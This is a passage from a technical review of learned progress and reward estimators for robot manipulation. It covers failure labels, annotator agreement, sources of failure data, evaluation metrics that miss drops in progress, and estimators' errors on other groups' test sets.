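Zhao and colleagues also label what went wrong, using 36 failure types, 15 failure outcomes and three recovery states. A failure type describes the faulty action, and an outcome describes the condition that is still unmet at a later check. For example, if the robot releases an object too far to the left, the type is a placement error, and the outcome is that the object is still in the wrong position when checked. The recovery state records whether the robot fixed the problem, tried and failed, or didn't try.

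The categories distinguish cases that a success label would merge, such as never getting a firm grasp and losing a grasp. A few successful rollouts also have failure labels (379 of the 8,988 annotated successes).

These failure labels didn't make the progress estimates more accurate. A model trained only on progress and success had a mean absolute error of 0.086, compared with 0.096 for one that also learned to name failures. When Zhao and colleagues gave the failure labels more weight in training, the error rose from 0.091 at the lowest weight to 0.102 at the highest. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but they give no reason to add a failure taxonomy if the only goal is to estimate progress. The labels may still be useful for diagnosing a policy or for adding penalties to its reward.

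### How well annotators agree

People can disagree about both what happened and when. For Event2Reward, Nie and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, find possible events and then examine them more closely. A human annotated each retained recording without seeing the model's answer. The model and human labels matched on the main type of event in 87.56% of 8,146 RoboArena recordings.

A third person reviewed 1,370 recordings with a disagreement or missing information. This reviewer first made a separate annotation, then compared it with the other two.

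| Result of the review | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Supported the human annotation | 1,079 |
| Supported the model's annotation | 230 |
| Both needed changes | 47 |
| Still unresolved | 14 |

When the human and the model disagreed, the human was right much more often, but the model caught some human mistakes. Annotations they agreed on were usually correct. In a check of 800 such recordings, only 26 needed changes. It would make sense for a developer with a limited budget to have people concentrate on the disagreements, although finding them requires two annotations of each recording.

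RoboFailAtlas relies more on a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which identifies the actions, failures and completed steps. A program then calculates progress from the steps. People check some of the results and correct the ones that automatic tests flag. For a subset that people reviewed independently, Zhao and colleagues report 92.5% agreement between two humans and 82.2% between Gemini and the final human version.

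The 82.2% measures the overlap between sets of failure labels, calculated as the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the human lists a lost grasp and an object in the wrong position, and Gemini lists only the lost grasp, the overlap is 0.5. If neither lists any failure, the overlap is 1, so rollouts without failures can raise the average. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 92.5%, so the gap between the two figures may not fairly measure how much worse the model is.

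More importantly, the 82.2% covers only failure types and outcomes. It doesn't cover progress values, which depend on which steps Gemini considered complete. The same annotation process also produced the progress labels in the test set, so an estimator can get a low error partly by reproducing Gemini's mistakes. It would be useful to check the labels by having people fill in the step checklist for a few hundred moments, especially just before and after a drop in progress.

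The Event2Reward figure has a similar limit, because it covers the type of event and not its timing. Nie and colleagues sent a recording for review if the two annotations placed an event boundary at least a tenth of the recording apart, so smaller differences could pass. Those differences are probably acceptable for their loss, which uses only frames that clearly show the object before the drop, after it or after the recovery.

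It would be a much bigger problem for REMORA, where the length of the error determines how far the target falls. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.01, if an annotator ended the error ten frames later, the target after the drop would be 0.20 instead of 0.30. A tenth of an average bottle recording is about 58 frames, longer than the average error in that dataset. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figure for their error intervals.

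## Choosing which failures to collect and how many

Collecting real failures to annotate takes up a robot and an operator, who has to make the robot fail. It takes less work to record a policy's own mistakes, film a person failing at the task or perturb a demonstration in simulation. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj tested how much an estimator learns from each of these sources. They varied only the source and number of failures, keeping the tasks, successful demonstrations and test set the same.

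### What each source costs

The comparison covers five tabletop tasks on one robot arm, including stacking cups, pouring and taking the lid off a pot.

| Source | What a new failure requires | Who scores it | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | An operator moves the arm through a failed attempt | A person | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | The robot tries the task on its own | A person | 5, 10 or 20 |
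| Human video | A person fails at the task on camera | A person | 5, 10 or 20 |
| Reconstructed scenes | Computing time | A program | 5 to 30 |

Hand guidance takes the most effort and reconstructed scenes take the least, with human video and policy rollouts in between. Human video should take less effort than policy rollouts because it doesn't need a robot, but Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected only 20 attempts per task for both. Each attempt gets one partial-credit score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2.

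### Turning one demonstration into 29 failures

For each task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues rebuilt the real scene in a simulator from camera recordings. They had to define the collision shapes of hollow and thin objects themselves, because otherwise grasping, inserting and pouring didn't work properly. They then replayed one successful hand-guided demonstration in the simulator and kept it only if it succeeded there too.

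To make a new attempt, a program moves the object to a different starting position and adjusts the gripper's path to match:

T′_WE = T′_WO · T_WO⁻¹ · T_WE

T_WO is the object's pose (its position and orientation) in the original scene, and T_WE is the gripper's. A prime marks the corresponding pose in the new scene. The product T_WO⁻¹ · T_WE is the gripper's pose relative to the object, which the formula keeps fixed. If the cup starts five centimeters further left at the same angle, the gripper's path also shifts five centimeters left.

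The program then applies one of seven edits to one stage of the task and leaves everything before that stage alone:

| Edit | Failure |
|---|---|
| truncate_before | The attempt ends before the stage begins |
| no_grip | The gripper doesn't close |
| collision_nudge | The robot bumps something |
| under_actuate | A movement falls short |
| halt_mid_transport | The robot stops while carrying the object |
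| early_release | The gripper opens too soon |
| goal_offset | The robot aims next to the goal |

These edits cover more of the task than the perturbations in DenseReward, which did not target the placing phase. Fang and colleagues made an object slip out of a closed gripper by rotating the wrist, but none of these edits specifically produces that failure.

The simulator scores each attempt using five milestones: touching the object, grasping it securely, lifting or partly manipulating it, aligning or placing it, and finishing the task. The score is p = 0.2k, where k is the number of milestones the robot reached in order, so a milestone doesn't count if the robot skipped an earlier one.

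A robot that lifts a cup and lets go too early scores 0.6 for reaching three milestones, the same as a robot that stops with the cup in the air. The rule counts milestones reached and subtracts nothing for the drop, whereas the checklist in RoboFailAtlas would no longer count the lift. The score becomes the progress label for the last frame, so the estimator mistakenly learns that a cup back on the table can mean 60% progress.

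For each task, the program picks 29 failures that vary in their edits, scores and appearance from the attempts that pass the checks, then adds the successful replay to make 30. A person must record the demonstration and set up the scene and milestones once per task, and the rest is automatic.

### Results with five attempts per task

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned the released *Robometer* model with low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also trained the model's three output networks.

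The model learned from failures by comparing pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 0.2, and by learning to predict each failed attempt's partial-credit score as the progress label for its last frame. All other progress labels came from successful recordings and edited videos, such as rewound ones, so even the hand-guided failures had no labels showing when progress fell.

The test set has 250 policy rollouts, each of which a person scored for partial credit. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues measured how well the adapted estimators ranked the rollouts and separated successes from failures.

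All four sources improved the estimator, and hand-guided failures helped most. Human video improved the ranking more than policy rollouts did, which is surprising because the rollouts show the same robot and the same kind of failure as the test, while the videos show a human hand.

One possible reason is that deliberate failures are more varied. Liang and colleagues note that the policy that produces the rollouts determines which mistakes they cover. A policy may make the same mistake five times, while a person can deliberately fail at a different stage each time. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would be easy to check by choosing five varied rollouts from a larger set.

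They also tried showing failures to a model without training it, using GVL, a method that has GPT-4o estimate how complete a task is in each of a set of shuffled video frames. Adding five scored attempts at the same task to the prompt made almost no difference, whichever source they came from. Each example had only one score for the whole attempt, which gives the model little help in judging individual frames. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Tian and colleagues did get some improvement from prompts with failure examples, so this result doesn't rule out prompting.

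### More failures can make the estimator worse

| Source | Effect of adding more attempts |
|---|---|
| Policy rollouts | 10 per task are as good as 5 hand-guided failures, but 20 are worse than no adaptation |
| Human video | Almost no change between 5 and 20 |
| Reconstructed scenes, realistic images | Improves up to 10, then declines, and is worse than no adaptation at 25 to 30 |
| Reconstructed scenes, plain images | As good as realistic images at 5, but worse than no adaptation at 10 |

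Ten attempts per task may not be the right number, because the length of training changed along with the amount of data. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for 3N steps, where N is the total number of training attempts, so going from 5 to 20 attempts on each of the five tasks adds 75 attempts and 225 training steps. They say they can't yet separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

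Their other results narrow down the cause, though. With 20 attempts per task, training on human video should have taken as many steps as training on policy rollouts, but only the rollouts made the estimator worse than the original. At ten per task, the realistic and plain simulations contained the same episodes, and only the plain version made it worse. Longer training alone can't explain these differences, but it could still be harmful with certain data, in which case stopping earlier might fix the problem. A useful experiment would keep the number of steps fixed while changing the number of attempts.

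Another possible cause is the balance between successes and failures. Successful demonstrations provide many of the progress labels, but their number stayed the same, so adding failures made them a smaller share of the training data. A large share of failures isn't always a problem, though. Robometer's developers adapted the same model to a dataset with 9,440 failures and only 1,282 successes, and its estimates still fell sharply after the robot dropped or spilled something.

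Failure detectors, which only judge whether an attempt succeeded, can also benefit from far more data. Pacaud and colleagues trained their detector, Guardian, on about 31,000 examples of successes and failures, and its accuracy rose steadily as they added data. So the peak at ten attempts may be specific to adapting an already trained estimator to a few tasks.

### How realistic simulated failures need to be

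Thiruvenkadam and colleagues built each simulated scene twice, once with textured objects and a background reconstructed from the real workspace, and once with plain objects and an empty background. The plain version was as useful as the realistic one at five attempts per task but harmful at ten.

The first few simulated failures may mainly teach the model what failing at these tasks looks like, which doesn't require realistic images. With more failures, the model may start to adapt to the simulator's appearance. The two versions also use different physics simulators (OmniGibson for the realistic one and MuJoCo for the plain one), so the images may not be the only cause of the difference.

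Pacaud and colleagues tested the value of simulation on a larger scale, by training the same detector on different data and measuring its accuracy on three real-world benchmarks:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real recordings, edited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

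Neither simulated data nor edited real data helped much on its own, but combining them did. Average accuracy across the three benchmarks was 0.71 without additional training, 0.69 with simulated data, 0.72 with edited real data and 0.82 with both. The combined set is also larger, at about 31,000 examples (18,000 simulated and 13,000 real). But the 18,000 simulated examples gave no average improvement, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

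Pacaud and colleagues made the failures in the real recordings by changing the instruction or replacing the final image with the first one, rather than by recording real mistakes. Pairing these failures with simulated ones still worked well, which suggests that a builder could get real-world images from edited recordings and physical mistakes from simulation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues didn't test such mixtures, because they adapted each estimator to one source at a time.

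A builder who already has some real failures can also use them to make more. *FailureGen* generates video of a recorded failure's motion in a new scene, and it produced 75 failure clips from 23 real failures and 26 successful recordings. The intended failure happened in 69 clips, and the other six showed a different one, so each clip was labelled by what was visible in it.

They added these clips to 66 real episodes and trained a detector to recognize failures as they happened. On recordings from a separate session, the detector found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best version trained only on the real episodes. False alarms fell from 5 to 0 in 41 successful episodes. This is promising for such a small set, but it is a preliminary test on one industrial task and doesn't show whether the clips would improve progress estimates.

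### Training policies with the adapted estimators

A better ranking of recorded attempts helps robot learning only if it leads to a better policy. To check whether it does, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained a robot on three of the five tasks: removing a lid, pouring and stacking cups. They compared the original Robometer with four adapted versions, one for each source.

The robot started with π0, an existing policy that turns random noise into actions. π0 stayed unchanged while a small network learned to choose the noise. All five versions started from the same data and then practiced each task for 10,000 steps. The reward combined estimated progress with a penalty of 1 for every step until the robot succeeded.

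A person judged whether the robot had succeeded, so a falsely high progress estimate couldn't trigger the reward for finishing. The experiment therefore tests how useful the estimates are when the success signal is already reliable. The differences might be larger if the estimator also judged success.

Averaged over the three tasks, policies trained with the original estimator succeeded in 40% of trials. Adapting the estimator with data from any of the four sources raised the average to between 60% and 73.3%, and the sources that took less effort performed comparably to hand guidance.

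Training with the original estimator's reward hurt performance most on cup stacking, where the success rate fell from 45% to 5%. Similarly, in a simulated drawer task in *CriticHack* (2026), Robometer's reward made the robot fail more often by acting on the wrong object, although it also increased successes.

Cup stacking also strongly affects the average. If the original estimator had left cup stacking at 45%, its average would have been 53.3% instead of 40%. Part of the benefit of adaptation may come from avoiding one bad failure rather than from improving learning on every task.

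### What 20 trials can show

Each success rate for a single task comes from 20 trials, so it is quite uncertain. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for similarly small experiments, gives a rough idea of how uncertain. For an observed success rate p̂ in n trials, its endpoints are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval. Applied to the results above, with the three tasks pooled for the averages, it gives:

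| Result | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stacking before training | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Cup stacking, original estimator | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Three tasks, original estimator | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| Three tasks, lowest adapted average | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| Three tasks, highest adapted average | 44 of 60 | 73.3% | 61% to 83% |

The drop on cup stacking is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two success rates were equal, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1% of experiments (Fisher's exact test). The gap between the original estimator and the best adapted one is also fairly convincing, but the gap between the original and the lowest adapted one is borderline.

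But the results aren't enough to rank the four sources. With 60 trials each, the difference between 60% and 73.3% could easily be chance. According to *Physical AI* (2026), reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

These intervals also leave out an important source of uncertainty, the variation between training runs. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and more trials of the same policy can't measure that variation. When robot time is limited, it may be better to repeat the training than to run more trials of each policy. Partial-credit scores could reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that takes 80 success-or-failure trials to establish, but only 18 with a continuous score.

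### Choosing an estimator before training a policy

Training a policy to test each estimator takes a lot of resources, so builders would like to choose an estimator by its scores on recorded attempts. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared these scores with the policies' success rates for 15 combinations of five estimators and three tasks. Success rates had a correlation of 0.40 with scores for ranking attempts (p = 0.139) and 0.24 with scores for detecting successes (p = 0.391).

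Neither result is clear evidence of a relationship. With 15 independent points, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.76, and these points aren't fully independent because they share estimators and tasks. The worst case was visible in the test scores, since the original estimator on cup stacking had both poor scores and a poor policy. Among the other combinations, a better score did not reliably mean a better policy.

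The way they chose the estimators may also have weakened the correlation. For each source, they used the test set to pick the number of attempts and the random seed, and trained policies only with the best-scoring estimator. This left out the poor estimators, such as the one adapted to 20 policy rollouts per task. Training policies with a few of them would show whether the scores can predict a bad result.

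Choosing this way also favors the cheaper sources, policy rollouts and human video, in the offline comparison. Each had three data sizes and three seeds, which gave nine estimators to choose from, while hand guidance had one data size and three seeds, which gave only three. The best of nine noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of three, even if the sources are equally good.

It also makes the sources that take less effort look easier to use than they are. The best estimator for policy rollouts was trained on 50 of them, ten for each task, but finding out that ten was better than 20 took a test set of 250 rollouts that people had scored. A builder without such a test set wouldn't know when to stop adding data. Five hand-guided failures per task might then be the safer choice, even though each attempt takes more work.

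### Did the failures cause the improvement?

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained every adapted version of Robometer on both failures and successes from the scenes used for testing, while the original had no additional training. Comparing them with the original shows that adaptation helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the failures, because no version was adapted to the successful demonstrations alone.

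The successes could have helped in two ways. They show the model the robot, the objects and the camera view, which matters for an estimator new to that room. They are also the source of the rewound and mismatched videos that Robometer trains on, so an estimator adapted only to successes would still be trained on some negative examples.

Much of the improvement could come from successes. When Fang and colleagues trained DenseReward without failures, it still achieved about three quarters of the total reduction in error. That figure may not apply to Robometer, which had already been trained on many failures, but it shows why this control is necessary.

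The comparison between sources is stronger evidence that the failures matter, because all the adapted estimators had the same successful demonstrations, yet their results ranged from clearly better than the original to worse. To measure how much the failures help, someone would have to adapt a sixth estimator to the successes alone, for the same number of steps, and use it to train policies on the same three tasks.

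### Failed attempts by screen-based agents

Software agents that operate a phone or computer can fail without damaging anything, and each failed attempt is easy to log. *ProgRM* (2025) trains a progress estimator on successful and failed attempts at tasks in a phone app for how-to articles. It collected 7,725 attempts from two language models, then added synthetic attempts, including random actions and attempts paired with the wrong instruction. The final dataset had 5,729 successes and 4,709 failures.

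To label a failed attempt, a program finds the sequence of actions that successful attempts at the same task have in common. If the sequence has five actions and the failed attempt contains the first three in order, its label rises to 0.6 and stays there. Useless scrolling therefore gets a flat label without anyone marking it as a stall. But the label never falls, so an agent that bookmarks an article and then removes the bookmark would keep the credit. The developers also made a second set of labels from the app's own milestone rewards.

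On 150 test tasks, agents trained with ProgRM's estimates succeeded 59.3% of the time when ProgRM learned from the common-action labels and 62.0% when it learned from the app's milestones. An agent trained with a reward model that only predicts success or failure reached 58.7%. The largest difference is only five tasks. All these reward models learned from the same attempts, so the experiment compares ways of labelling attempts and doesn't measure the value of including failures.

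Later work on screen-based agents uses failed attempts without estimating progress. *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each proposed action is useful, so an agent can learn from situations it reached in both failed and successful attempts. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) trains a model on synthetic failures, made by changing the instructions, to predict whether the whole task succeeded.

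## Testing whether estimates fall when progress is lost

Whichever failures a builder trains on, the finished estimator needs a test that would catch it rising after a drop. The most common test can't do this. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the estimates for a recording and the order of its frames. If there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of frames, and d is the difference between a frame's place in the recording and the rank of its estimate. An estimator whose estimates rise throughout the recording gets a perfect score of 1.

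### A missed drop with a perfect score

Suppose a robot carries a cup for seven frames, drops it before the eighth and then starts to recover it. One estimator gives the true progress at every frame, and the other adds 0.10 per frame.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
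| Clock rule | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The accurate estimator's squared rank differences add up to 82, so its VOC is 1 − 492/990, or about 0.50, compared with 1 for the clock rule.

| Test | Accurate estimator | Clock rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with frame order (VOC) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation with true progress | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.165 |
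| Change in the estimate at the drop | −0.45 | +0.10 |

Smaller setbacks hardly change VOC. *UR-VC* (2026), a method for correcting time-based progress labels, lowers the estimate when a slipping grasp puts wrinkles back into a cloth. At 13.4% of frames, its estimates fell by more than 0.02 over the next 1.7 seconds or so, yet their correlation with normalized time was still 0.98. An estimator can therefore have a high VOC whether it detects small setbacks or misses all of them.

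VOC is still useful on clean successes, where progress does rise throughout. Qin and colleagues calculate it only on those recordings, leaving out failures and recoveries. Even on these recordings, a good score mainly shows that an estimator can follow an ordinary execution.

### Measuring the fall

The simplest fix is to keep the rank correlation but compute it against labels that fall during setbacks, instead of frame order. Wang and colleagues, who built REMORA, do this because VOC can penalize a correct decrease. They also report mean absolute error, which can rank estimators differently. On the bottle task, SARM had a better rank correlation than REMORA (0.978 compared with 0.959) but a slightly larger error. Rank correlation ignores the size of a fall. Mean absolute error takes size into account, but it depends on the exact label values, so any arbitrary choices in the labelling rule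 affect it.

Both measures also average over a whole recording, which can hide poor estimates during a mistake. Marked errors make up only about 3% of the stage-labelled frames in the bottle data, so an estimator could do badly on all of those frames and still have a low average error.

Another option is to compare pairs of frames. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator and a benchmark of 1,101 attempts at 90 tasks, about 60% of them unsuccessful. For each pair, the test checks whether the second frame shows more progress than the first, less, or about the same (within 0.10). In the cup example, progress is lower at frame 10 than at frame 7, so the clock rule gets that pair wrong. It still gets 30 of the 45 possible pairs (67%) right because most pairs don't span the drop.

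That figure is a useful reference for the benchmark results, although the real attempts vary much more. The last column shows how often a model's estimate for the final frame fell in the correct third of the progress scale.

| Model | Pairs within successes | Pairs within unsuccessful attempts | Final frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng-27B | 80.9% | 69.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 81.5% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
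| Robometer | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.6% |
| Flora Rewarder | 79.1% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| RoboReward 8B | 72.9% | 59.0% | 57.3% |
| DenseReward, three frames | 52.7% | 50.7% | 40.1% |

Robometer almost matches the two best models on successes and falls clearly behind them only on unsuccessful attempts and final frames. In one unsuccessful attempt, a robot lifts a fork and then drops it outside a box, so the reference falls from 70% to 0% in a single frame. Yuheng-27B's estimate fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's was 71%.

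The comparison favors the top two models, because their prompts included labelled frames from a successful demonstration of the same task. Robometer, Flora Rewarder, RoboReward and DenseReward can't use such frames and received only the instruction. Yuheng also learned from labels made with the same procedure as the benchmark's, although people checked the benchmark labels.

### Timing and false alarms

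The most direct test is to examine the estimate around a marked event. Qin and colleagues check whether the estimate drops and rebounds around each annotated retry. *RoboValue* (2026) divides an attempt that goes wrong into phases, such as the failure and the attempted recovery, and checks which way the estimate moves in each.

In separate tests of each phase, RoboFAC, a model built for analysing robot failures, lowered its estimates during failures more consistently than Robometer did, while Robometer was better at raising them during successful recoveries. In failed recoveries, several models tended to raise the estimate when the robot began to correct its mistake, but were less likely to lower it again when the correction failed. An estimator like that would reward a robot for reaching towards a dropped cup, and the robot could keep the reward without ever picking the cup up.

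A fall at the right moment can also be a coincidence. In one *RoboValue* example, RoboFAC's estimate fell near the start of the failure, but it had fallen by more earlier, while the robot was working normally. A test based only on the marked event would count this as a success.

A builder could measure the change in the estimate over a fixed window after each marked drop, then count equally large falls in uneventful windows from the same recordings. If an estimator falls falsely in 5% of uneventful windows, and a recording has 40 such windows and one real drop, it would produce on average two false falls for every real drop, even if it detected every drop. If the reward is the change in estimated progress, each false fall would penalize an action that lost no progress.

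These tests need recordings with labeled setbacks, which many benchmarks lack. According to Liang and colleagues, Robometer's benchmark of 571 videos includes natural failures but doesn't label lost progress. Their RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos, includes natural failures and labels lost progress.

### How well estimators agree with people

Human judgements avoid the need to choose a progress value for every frame. Tian and colleagues tested three estimators against the human scores for real rollouts in RoboArena. They used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each:

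- ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment.
- GVL, the prompting method, here with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o.
- The released 8B version of Robo-Dopamine, which also received an image of the finished task from a successful attempt. They removed that attempt from the test.

They summed each estimator's outputs over an attempt and ranked attempts at the same task by the total. Accuracy is the share of pairs of attempts with different human scores that the estimator ranked in the same order as the evaluators, so random guessing would get 0.5.

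| Type of task | Number of tasks | Accuracy of the three estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Reorient an object | 68 | Low to mid 0.6 range |
| Pour | 30 | Low to mid 0.6 range |
| Use a tool | 47 | 0.52–0.62 |

The other tasks involved pushing or pulling, opening or closing, and stacking. Accuracy was generally lower on tasks where judging required more attention to how the robot did them. On tool use, at least one estimator was barely better than guessing, though the small number of tasks makes differences between the three estimators uncertain.

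In one recording, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three estimators gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup, and the estimates from GVL and ReWiND kept rising even as some nuts landed outside the plate.

These examples are clear errors, but the accuracy figures measure more than missed setbacks. Evaluators may have preferred an attempt for its steadier grasp or safer contact, so an estimator that measured progress perfectly could still rank attempts differently. If an application needs to measure both progress and quality, it may be better to estimate them separately than to combine them in one number.

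Adding up the estimates can also distort the ranking if the videos differ in length. If an attempt's estimates rise evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 frames, they total about 50. If another attempt's estimates stay at 0.4 for 300 frames, they total about 120, even though it never finishes the task. Sampling the same number of frames from every video or ranking the attempts by their final estimates would avoid this.

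Tian and colleagues argue that the reward model's calibration limits how much a policy can improve. This makes sense in principle, but *The Right Kind of Wrong* found only a weak link between offline scores and policy success, so accuracy on these pairs can't replace a policy experiment.

### Did the ReWiND baseline use rewinding?

Tian and colleagues conclude that negatives made from successful recordings can't faithfully represent the failures of a robot acting on its own. Whether their ReWiND results bear on rewinding depends on how they trained the model, and the paper leaves this unclear. The loss they print is:

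Σ [(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²]

The first term fits the estimate r_t to normalized time. The second pushes the estimate r_t⁻ for a synthetic negative towards zero. ReWiND does the same for mismatched instructions, but it gives rewound clips labels that fall gradually.

They also say they followed ReWiND's released code, so the formula may just be a simplification. They describe the negatives as shuffled or perturbed successes and never mention rewinding by name. The result is therefore weak evidence about rewinding in particular.

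The poor performance may also be due to the training data. The ReWiND model in this experiment was reportedly trained only on Open X-Embodiment, without demonstrations from the test scenes, and ReWiND's original ablation had already shown that it ranks rollouts badly without such demonstrations. The experiment still shows that a ReWiND model trained this way is unreliable on new robots and rooms.

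### Adding failures to the prompt

To find out whether real failures would help, Tian and colleagues added them to GVL's prompt, which requires no training. They tried three versions, each with more information than the last:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions of common failures at the task | Little or none |
| Descriptions and video frames of real failures | About 8% better on pick-and-place and push-or-pull tasks |
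| Descriptions, frames and a progress score for each frame | About 10% better even on tool use and pouring |

To produce the descriptions, a language model condensed the evaluators' comments into general warnings, such as that the robot grasps the right object but doesn't let go. Video frames helped when the failure was visually obvious. For subtler failures, GVL needed an example of how the score should change over time. In one attempt, the robot dropped a wiper at frame 20, and GVL lowered the score sharply only when the prompt included frame-by-frame scores for a failure.

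Tian and colleagues generated those scores with GVL instead of marking them by hand. They had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times, with some randomness, and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

This guarantees much less than an annotated drop would. If GVL had only a 50% chance of ordering a pair correctly, it would still have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of at least one correct result in ten, so a set of scores could pass by luck even if they fell at the wrong time. Still, these rough labels seemed to help, which is encouraging.

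It is less clear how well the benefit carries over to new attempts. The examples came from the evaluation tasks, and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers excluded those attempts from the scoring. Some tasks have only two attempts to rank, so an example from one of those tasks would be one of the two. If GVL scored an attempt whose low scores were already in the prompt, the gain would be partly an artefact. Repeating the experiment with examples from attempts that aren't scored would settle this.

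The results seem to conflict with *The Right Kind of Wrong*, where five scored attempts in the prompt barely helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 is a stronger model and may be better at applying an example to a new video. In the most successful version, GPT-5 also had a score for each frame instead of one for the whole attempt.

Labels can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also improved on simple tasks when it had only descriptions and video frames. But those descriptions included what had gone wrong, which a score of 0.4 leaves out. Testing both models with both kinds of example would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the examples.

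### Alternatives to collecting more failures

Tian and colleagues use these results to argue for collecting and releasing more failures, and they discuss four objections. One is that the web data used to train vision-language models already includes many accidents. They reply that this footage rarely shows robots and doesn't come with human judgements of what to penalize. Their results support this reply, since GPT-5 had that general training and still gave rising scores when nuts were spilled.

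A second objection is that the estimators lack information about force, touch and sound. The reply is that people can judge these attempts without such signals. This is convincing for a spill in plain view, but less so for a loose grasp. The RoboArena evaluators could also presumably watch the actual robot, and may have seen things the cameras missed.

Another proposal is to have the estimator report its uncertainty, so that a robot can ignore estimates for unfamiliar situations. This is attractive because nobody can collect every possible failure, especially the dangerous ones. But Tian and colleagues point out that successes alone provide almost no information about how often an estimator wrongly approves a failure. If the estimator misjudged a dropped cup but reported low uncertainty, the robot would also still use the estimate. Developers can combine the two approaches by using a modest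 set of real failures to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

The last alternative is to write explicit rules for success, for example in a logic that describes what must happen and in what order. Rules are easier to inspect and need less data, and a rule may well be the better choice for putting a cup on a shelf if the robot can reliably locate the cup. But rules are hard to write for more open-ended tasks, such as wiping a table or folding a shirt neatly.

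### Results on other groups' failures

Even an estimator trained on thousands of failures can do badly on another group's recordings. Three groups have tested some of the same released models, with these mean absolute errors:

| Model | DenseReward test set | RoboFailAtlas | Yuheng benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.336 | 0.274 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.229 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.275 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
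| RoboReward 8B | 0.230 | 0.256 | 0.185 |
| Best model by the test's developers | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.098 |

Each group's own model has an error of 0.10 or less on that group's test set, while the other models' errors range from 0.185 to 0.366. DenseReward's error is about four times as high on RoboFailAtlas as on its own test set. Robometer, which was trained on many more recordings, gives estimates far from the reference labels on both test sets.

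One cause is that the groups define progress differently. Suppose a 100-frame attempt includes a successful grasp at frame 40 and a drop at frame 60. A label like Fang and colleagues' could rise evenly to 0.6 at the drop, then decay evenly to 0 by the end. Under Zhao and colleagues' checklist, with one step for holding the cup and one for placing it, progress would be 0 until the grasp, 0.5 until the drop and 0 afterwards. The average difference between the two curves is about 0.21. An estimator that reproduced the first curve perfectly would have that error on the second solely because the definitions differ.

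Unfamiliar tasks also increase error. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on ten of their 50 tasks, with the same labelling rule throughout. Its error was 0.120 on those ten tasks and 0.176 on all 50. If every task counts about equally, the error on the other 40 was about 0.19, so moving to new tasks added roughly 0.07.

DenseReward's error rose by about 0.255 between the two test sets. New tasks might account for 0.07 of that, and different labels could explain much of the rest. This calculation is rough because the 0.21 comes from a single invented attempt, errors from different causes don't simply add up, and RoboFailAtlas also differs from DenseReward's training data in its robots, cameras and scenes.

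Unfamiliar failures seem to account for a smaller part of DenseReward's error. On the Yuheng benchmark, the three-frame version had an error of 0.288 on unsuccessful attempts and almost as much, 0.256, on successes, which points to unfamiliar scenes or a different progress scale. Robometer's error differed more, from 0.189 on successes to 0.262 on unsuccessful attempts, so failures account for a larger part of its error.

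Robometer's results also suggest a mismatch of scale. On RoboFailAtlas, it had the largest progress error of the four released models but was the best of them at separating successful endings from failed ones. Its AUROC for that separation was 0.75, and AUROC doesn't depend on scale. The model by Zhao and colleagues reached 0.995, though, so different labels don't fully explain Robometer's weaker performance.

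The way a model receives the video can also change the result. Liu and colleagues tested Robometer twice on the same attempts with the same labels. Its error was 0.229 when it received eight frames from the whole recording and 0.293 when it received only the frames up to each moment. The second setting is the realistic one for a robot that needs a reward while it acts.

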